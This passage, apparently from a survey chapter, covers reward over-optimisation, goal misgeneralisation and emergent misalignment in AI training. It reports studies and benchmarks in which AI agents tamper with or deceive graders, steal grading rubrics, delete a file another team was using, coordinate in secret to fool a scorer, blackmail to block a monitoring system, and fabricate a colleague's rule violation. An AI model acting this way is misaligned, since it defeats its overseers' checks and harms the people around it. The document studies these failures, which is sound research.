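In the example, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 72 degrees. The last part of the path, along the edge of the square, is 45 degrees from the proxy. These angles add up to 117 degrees, so the rule stops training when thoroughness reaches its limit, with the true reward at its peak of 0.70. If the developers knew the angle between the rewards was at most 45 degrees, they could safely continue, because no true reward that close to the proxy penalises padding.

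The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It has to protect against the worst true reward within the angle, and the actual one is usually more favourable. If users in the example slightly liked padding, at 0.1 points, stopping early would lose some true reward for no benefit. The guarantee also fails if the developers underestimate the angle. In addition, the frequencies that define a policy's position are hard to estimate for large systems.

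### Over-optimisation curves for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report the best-known measurements for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

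They used two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. They measured how far each method had moved the policy from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed these curves:

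$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance the policy can usefully move and the gain at the peak. Gao and colleagues proposed this curve from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

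Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. Penalising drift from the original model acted only like stopping early, since it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

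A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence that the curve rises and then falls.

### Results from 2026

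Gao and colleagues found no neat law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. The average gain over the original policy can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence the developers allow, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The term with $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ normally distributed values is only about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the average. Developers should therefore let $K$ grow roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of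 data. With a smaller $K$ they miss possible gains, and with a larger one they risk over-optimising.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0% and fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. Both logarithmic curves imply sharply diminishing returns. If every answer is relevant, the formula's ceiling rises by about 37% when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000. The experiments reweighted or selected answers that a fixed model had already written, so they don't show that the law holds when training changes the policy.

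Researchers disagree about how general the rise and fall is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that over-optimisation appears under reinforcement learning, direct training on preferences and best-of-$n$ selection, and concludes that strong optimisation systematically pushes a policy towards flaws the proxy can't detect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) objects that an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce any particular pattern. If the proxy always equals the true reward plus 5 points, every score is wrong but the ranking is perfect, so optimisation does no harm. The paper cites Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions for steady improvement, immediate decline, and even a decline followed by improvement. The objection is right about the theory, and experiments by Karwowski and colleagues support it. The outcome depends on whether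 the behaviours that raise the score most are also the ones it misjudges.

A proxy score can also improve when performance on the intended task does not. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised the measured quality of a model's reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started to mimic the expected wording, and was no more precise at identifying defects.

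### Whether more proxies help

A natural remedy is to average several proxies, in the hope that their errors cancel. Suppose $k$ reward models score the same attempt, and reward model $i$ gives it

$$s_i = v + c + e_i$$

Here $v$ is the attempt's true value, $c$ is an error that all the reward models share, and $e_i$ is reward model $i$'s own error. The variances are 1 for $v$, 1 for $c$ and 4 for each $e_i$, and all three have an average of zero. Averaging divides the variance of the separate errors by $k$ but leaves the shared error unchanged. If everything is normally distributed and independent, the expected true value for an average score $\bar s$ is

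$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid \bar s] = \frac{1}{1 + 1 + 4/k}\;\bar s$$

This is a case of a formula that Gao and colleagues give, in which the true value's share of the score equals its share of the variance. The last column below shows what happens if the developers generate 1,000 attempts and keep the one with the highest average score:

| Proxies | Variance of average score | Expected true value per point of score | Expected true value of the best of 1,000 |
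|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 2.25 | 4/9 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1/2 | 2.3 |

A perfect grader would find an attempt worth about 3.2. Averaging four proxies instead of using one achieves more than half of the improvement that averaging can ever bring. The value per point never exceeds 1/2, because every proxy contains the same error. Four proxies with no shared error would also reach 1/2. Developers may therefore gain more from a proxy that makes different mistakes, such as a set of hidden tests, than from a fifth reward model trained on the same human comparisons. Raters who like confident explanations would mislead all five. Shared error may be why Eisenstein and colleagues, in 2023 work cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

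The example assumes that the errors are independent of the true value and keep the same distribution as the policy changes. Training can break both assumptions, since it searches for whatever raises the score. The example also assumes normal errors, under which a higher score always means a higher expected true value, so the true reward can flatten out relative to the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues observed falls, and concluded that real reward models must have either a different kind of noise or some further flaw.

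Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, can make the likely true value fall as the proxy score rises. A grader with a rare bug that awards enormous scores would have errors of this kind. Suppose a single proxy's error $e$ follows the Cauchy distribution, whose density is proportional to $1/(1+e^2)$, while the true value is still normal with variance 1. The most likely true value is then 1.0 for an attempt that scores 2, but 0.74 for a score of 3, 0.2 for a score of 10, and 0.02 for a score of 100. A huge score is almost certainly the result of an error, so it is much weaker evidence of good work than a moderately high score.

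Averaging doesn't help in this case, because the average of any number of independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single one. The median does better, since one extreme score can't move it far. But if all the proxies share the heavy-tailed error, the median shifts with it.

### Limits on each score

Developers can stop optimising each proxy reward at the point where it ceases to be useful. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on everyday dialogue. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other automatic measures of wording and diversity as a stand-in for true quality.

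When the researchers trained on either reward alone, true quality rose and then fell. They call the reward score at which quality peaked a proxy point. They then plotted quality against both scores together and fitted a smooth surface to the data. The surface peaked at a different pair of scores from the two separate proxy points, which they attribute to correlation between the rewards. This explanation is reasonable, since training on one correlated reward also raises the other. But they didn't test it by varying the correlation, and no single run reached the surface's peak.

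Their best method tries to keep the model as close as possible to its original version while holding both scores at the joint proxy points. It adjusts the weight on each reward using a version of the Lagrangian rule for enforcing limits. The weights can become negative, so a reward that has passed its proxy point becomes a penalty. This method produced better quality than fixed weights, although Moskovitz and colleagues allowed ten preliminary runs for tuning each. It also maintained quality better when they trained for three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did using the proxy points they had found for each reward separately.

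A related method, which maximised both rewards but capped each at its proxy point, performed worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. All of these methods need some access to true quality to find the thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues found them more efficiently with a search that adjusts the thresholds within a single run, but developers would still need people or another trusted judge to evaluate the model during that run. The study also used only two rewards and one small model, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work for a coding agent with dozens of signals.

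### How often current models cheat

Over-optimisation curves describe what happens during training, while tests of finished models measure how often they take illegitimate shortcuts on new tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

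| Models | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The range across the 20 models is far too wide to be noise, but small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The results don't show why the models differ. Developers may have used better graders, trained specifically against cheating, or both.

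The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early set of programming tasks, often by trying to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. Some of the most elaborate cheating happened in July 2026, during the cybersecurity test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic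 scorer.

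## How different goals can fit the same rewards

Suppose the coding agent's developers repair every fault in its grader. They write hidden tests for each training task, check that all the tests are right, and block the agent's access to the scoring program. Code that only handles ten dates as special cases now fails, so only working programs earn a high score. The agent could still learn the wrong goal. "Make the code correct", "make the tests pass" and "please the grader" all lead to the same code on every training task, so they earn the same reward. They lead to different code only in situations that training left out, such as when a user's test wrongly treats 30 February as a valid date. One such situation isn't enough to tell all three goals apart. If only a program checks the result, an agent that aims to pass tests behaves like one that aims to please the grader, so telling those two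 apart requires a careful human reviewer.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different goal from the intended one. This differs from reward hacking, where the agent would still score well if the developers ran their original grader in the new environment.

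An agent can get low reward because it is incompetent or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show the difference in *Goal Misgeneralization* with an agent that earns points by visiting coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. In training, a scripted partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is incompetence. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and lost points again and again. An agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so this agent's competence made the result worse.

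The agent's input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. Training had never rewarded following itself, but the agent had also been trained to predict its partner's position, which may have encouraged the habit. The case is still better evidence than most, because the agent came from an earlier project and nobody had designed it to fail this way.

Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test for telling a misdirected agent from an incompetent one. It compares two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$:

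$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The sum on the left covers possible goals $R$, and the one on the right covers fixed rules $d$ that turn each observation into an action. The function $\eta$ gives the probability of each goal or rule before anyone sees the path. If the reward is low and $p_{\text{agent}}$ is larger, the policy is misgeneralising. On a small grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that wandered until it happened on a memorised route. The researchers scripted these paths, so the result checks the definition and not a trained network. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system could easily adapt to the intended goal in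 the new situation. Their definition doesn't require the system to represent any goal internally.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

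The agent sometimes touched the coin on the way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests this small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues found that making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's score, so most of its successes were probably accidental.

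This behaviour could come from a goal of moving right or a goal of reaching the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. But the critic, which predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and its predictions were about the same with or without a coin in view. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned different proxies from the same reward.

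In another game, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to earn the most reward. In new levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The agent now pursued keys much as if they were a goal in themselves, even though they had been useful in training only for opening chests.

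### Colour, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. It seemed to have learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this description was too simple. They trained more than 1,000 agents in smaller mazes. Within each experiment, the runs differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and, in this case, the training mazes. Many agents trained on yellow lines chose a green line over a yellow gem, but others trained the same way chose the gem.

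Whether an agent appears to prefer shape or colour depends on which colour values it relies on. A computer image stores separate brightness values for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. In the green values, a green line looks identical to the yellow line from training, so an agent that relies on those values goes to the green line and appears to prefer shape. In the red values, a green line is dark and the yellow gem is bright, so an agent that relies on them goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour. Nothing in training favoured one set of values over the other. An agent's preference between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, which is a strong but incomplete relationship.

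In a batch of 512 agents trained with different random seeds to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If large models vary in the same way, a finding about one model's goal may not hold after its developers retrain it with another seed. These agents are tiny, though, and training a leading language model 512 times to check would be too expensive.

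### The training objective and the system's own

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated such results with a distinction between two objectives. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects a system, which in reinforcement learning is usually expected reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the trained system uses when it searches among its own options. If the system searches perfectly, the two are related as follows:

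$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Training selects the weights $\theta$ whose policy scores best on the base objective, $O_{\text{base}}$, but the policy itself is the one that scores best on the mesa-objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. The mesa-objective therefore affects the training score only through the behaviour it produces. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red and nothing else is. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" would earn the same reward in training, but they would lead the agent to different places in a building with blue doors and red chairs. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of matching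 the base objective to what the designers want.

A system with the wrong mesa-objective can still behave well for several reasons. A cleaning robot might want to sweep dusty floors, and so keep them clean until it has a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another might want as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner, and clean well until it discovers the soil in a potted plant. A third might want to minimise the amount of matter in existence, and clean only because it mistakenly believes that this destroys the dirt. Correcting that belief would make the robot behave worse, so further learning can expose a wrong goal that was harmless only because of a false belief.

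Many trained systems may contain no explicit objective. Hubinger and colleagues accept this, and Langosco and colleagues say their experiments neither demonstrate nor address internal search. A network could run to the end of a CoinRun level by moving right and jumping at obstacles, without comparing any plans. Goal misgeneralisation therefore doesn't require an explicit objective. But a system that searches for ways to achieve the wrong goal could go further wrong than one that relies on fixed habits, because it could find methods that never appeared in training. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search makes a system's goals coherent, but say they don't know whether it is necessary or sufficient for that.

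### Several goals in one network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of the maze networks from Langosco and colleagues' experiments. The network controlled a mouse that earned reward for reaching cheese, which during training was always within a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. The researchers placed the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and often headed for the corner in the rest.

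Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork in the path predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for path length. A planner that only minimized the number of steps would ignore straight-line distance, so the result suggests that seeing cheese nearby draws the mouse towards it.

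Mini and colleagues then looked for the cheese's location inside the network. Halfway through the network, 128 grids of numbers represent features of the maze. The researchers found 11 grids whose high values follow the cheese, and replaced them with the values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 grids often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze.

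These interventions are stronger evidence than behaviour alone because they show that the network uses the representation to choose its moves. But they gave only partial control. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than editing all 11 grids did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The results also don't show that the network compares possible routes. Mini and colleagues describe it as pursuing different goals in different contexts, but one could also describe it as following a single rule, "go to the cheese if it looks close, and otherwise towards the corner". Both descriptions predict the same moves, and neither matches the goal that the reward specified. A coding agent could similarly aim for correct code when a bug is easy to understand and for passing tests when it isn't.

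### What decides among goals that fit equally well

If several goals earn the same reward, something other than the reward must determine which one a system learns. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour simple goals. There are many more proxies than exact copies of the base objective, so at least one proxy is likely to be simpler than the objective itself. Proxies can also save computation. For example, humans evolved to avoid pain directly, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

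Ease of learning may matter too. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training favours proxies that a system can achieve more often than the real goal. In the game with scarce keys, picking up a key happened more often than earning the final reward and usually led to it. Passing tests has a similar advantage for the coding agent, which can run the tests and read the results within seconds, while establishing correctness on untested inputs takes more reasoning.

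Training can fail to separate two goals even when the data contains the information that distinguishes them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward only when a lamp lights up, and a button that always turns on the lamp ten seconds after it is pressed. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But an agent that wants to press the button and one that wants light will both press it as often as they can, so they earn the same reward.

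These arguments are plausible, but they don't predict which proxy an agent will learn in a given case. The colour experiments show that this can depend on the random seed. The game-playing agents also started from random weights, whereas a coding agent starts as a language model with habits and concepts learned from a huge amount of text. It may already have a good concept of correct code, which could make writing correct code an easier goal to learn. But its training text may also include many examples of people cutting corners to make tests pass.

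### Rewards assigned at random

Removing all useful information from the reward can help measure how much the starting model contributes. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. They gave each of its answers a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. After 300 steps of GRPO, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark had risen by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised accuracy by 24.1 points. The same kinds of reward helped most Llama and OLMo models very little, and sometimes made them worse.

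Much of the improvement coincided with increased use of a habit the Qwen model already had. In 65% of its answers, it reasoned by writing Python code, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Accuracy also rose when the researchers encouraged code through the prompt instead, which supports the idea that the habit caused some of the gain.

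Random rewards are as likely to push an answer up as down, so on average the basic policy gradient is zero. To explain how they could still strengthen a habit, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability, typically to about 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall by 20%, but it can't rise by 20% because no probability exceeds 1. The limit therefore restrains its falls more than its rises, and random pushes tend to make an already likely token more likely.

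Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems during its original training. According to a later review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete only 3.8%. On a new, uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave consistent improvements. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. It proposes that a stronger model suffers less from random rewards because it writes fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by chance. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although that model almost never reasoned in code,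 so Qwen's coding habit can't be the whole explanation.

The 2026 experiments by Mao and colleagues, in which random rewards helped a model even when random tokens replaced the questions, included a more direct test of the starting model's role. They took two snapshots of the same OLMo model. The earlier one came from the end of its main training on general text, and the later one from shortly after the start of a further stage with more specialised material. They recorded answers from each snapshot, assigned random rewards, and trained both snapshots on exactly the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination:

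| Snapshot that wrote the answers | Snapshot trained | Accuracy before | Best run | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

The later snapshot gained more from identical training, so the difference must come from the snapshot itself and not from how many wrong answers earned a reward. The comparison on the earlier snapshot's answers is weaker evidence, because the run that reached 80% accounts for nearly all of the mean gain of 4.5 points. The other fifteen runs gained less than half a point on average. The comparison on the later snapshot's answers doesn't depend on one run. The researchers generated the arithmetic problems themselves, so memorised test questions can't fully explain the results.

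Mao and colleagues also trained snapshots in the usual way, on new answers from the model being trained. Neither correct nor random rewards helped much with snapshots from very early in the model's original training. With a snapshot from the end of the main stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by only 4.3. With one from shortly afterwards, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, although only four of the eight runs made large gains. Across twelve snapshots from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards varied from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

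These experiments measured accuracy, not goals. They show that a reward can strengthen behaviour it doesn't single out, and that the effect depends on what the model was already disposed to do. It would be reasonable to expect the same when two goals fit the same rewards, though none of these studies tested that. The choice of reward still mattered, since correct rewards usually produced larger and more reliable gains.

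### More varied training

The natural remedy is to include training situations in which the intended goal and its proxies earn different rewards. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in new levels. Shah and colleagues placed it at random within the last 20% of every training level, and their agent then found it wherever it was placed. They also trained agents to collect apples in a world of monsters, where the agents needed shields only while monsters remained. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. An agent trained on games of 100 steps learned to switch to apples.

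In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear during training. The agent kept relying on the corner until that area was quite large, probably because going to the corner was still a good way to get near the cheese. The amount of variation may therefore matter less than whether it reduces the reward the agent gets for following a proxy such as going to the corner.

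Even useful variation can have too little influence on the average reward. Suppose 10 of the coding agent's 1,000 training tasks contain a faulty test, and the grader rewards the agent for reporting it. An agent that only wants to pass tests scores 1 on the other 990 tasks and 0 on these ten, for an average of 0.99. The intended agent averages 1.00, so training that stops slightly short of the best possible average could produce either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an alternative that looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

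$$\min_\pi \max_\ell \big[J^*_\ell - J_\ell(\pi)\big]$$

Here $J_\ell(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward on task $\ell$, and $J^*_\ell$ is the highest that any policy could achieve. The agent that wants to pass tests has a regret of 1 on the faulty tasks, so this criterion rules it out. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret. In its experiments on small grid worlds, agents trained on randomly varied levels still misgeneralised. Methods that choose training levels by estimated regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst regret.

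Either approach can use only tasks that developers thought to allow for. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule social plans for a user, Alice, before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she prefers video calls, but the assistant keeps booking restaurants. Its developers could have varied the restaurants, friends and times in training and still not have thought to include a pandemic.

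Shah and colleagues also suggest training several systems and asking a person to decide when they disagree. This would have exposed the problem in the maze agents, since some went for the green line and others for the gem, but not in the CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin across several training seeds. A goal of pleasing the grader may persist however varied the training tasks are, because a policy that correctly predicts what the grader prefers earns high reward on all of them, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

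## How rewarded behaviour spreads to other situations

Training adjusts the same weights that the policy uses in every situation, so behaviour rewarded in one setting can appear in others where nobody rewarded it. OpenAI has traced a mostly harmless example through several versions of ChatGPT.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained in November 2025 that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The models were using the creatures in metaphors. The increase didn't look alarming until GPT-5.4, when the words became much more common.

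ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and one option, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful with language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often, on average, as other responses. The instructions explained some of this difference. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words. Since methods like GRPO compare attempts at the same task, even a small preference for a word can steadily make it more common.

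OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. For example, if the rate tripled in Nerdy responses, it also roughly tripled in other responses, though from a much lower starting point.

The habit could also spread to later models, because developers often use a model's outputs as examples for the next round of imitation training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training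 before anyone found the cause. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to Codex, its coding product, that discouraged mentions of goblins.

OpenAI reports no training run that left out only the Nerdy reward, so its evidence is circumstantial. The evidence is still fairly strong, because the words were concentrated where the reward applied and the reward measurably favoured them. The explanation is also simple, since it requires only that the model picked up a habit of speech and used it in other situations.

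### From passing tests to framing a colleague

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. Outsiders couldn't check the result directly because Anthropic had used its own models and training environments. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published a version of the study that used open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

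The experiment involved training four models, two from the Olmo 3 family (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family (20 and 120 billion). The tasks were hard programming problems, and flaws in the testing software let a program pass without solving the problem. A model earned 1 point for setting out its reasoning in the required format and 4 more if its program also passed the tests. A correctly formatted response that exploited the flaws therefore earned 5 points, the same as a real solution, while an honest failure earned 1.

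In the prompted version, the researchers described the flaws in the instructions and asked the model not to exploit them. In the document version, they left the flaws out of the instructions, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 invented articles and papers that described the flaws. As a control, they ran the same reinforcement learning with the flaws disabled.

They then gave the models four tests that had nothing to do with programming. Two consist of questions, some general and some about AI alignment. In the monitoring test, a company is about to install a system that can detect misaligned AI, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. In the colleague test, the model is a trading assistant whose role will expand if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules, which gives it a reason to fabricate a violation. These are the rates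 of misaligned responses. The prompted runs are among the worst that the researchers saw, while the document runs are all those in which a model learned to cheat:

| Model | Version | General questions | Alignment questions | Monitoring test | Colleague test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompted | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompted | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompted | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
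| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

An average over the tests would hide how much the results varied between tests, runs and models. The model that framed its colleague 65% of the time gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the general questions. In a second run with a different random seed, the same model framed its colleague much less often. GPT-OSS 20B showed more misconduct in the monitoring test than in the colleague test, the opposite of the Olmo models of the same version.

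The controls support a real but uneven effect. In the prompted version, most models that cheated did worse than the controls on the monitoring and colleague tests, although GPT-OSS 120B barely changed. In the document version, the increase was clear for Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, because the 7B control had also drifted towards misconduct. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment was not easy to produce, although cheating was.

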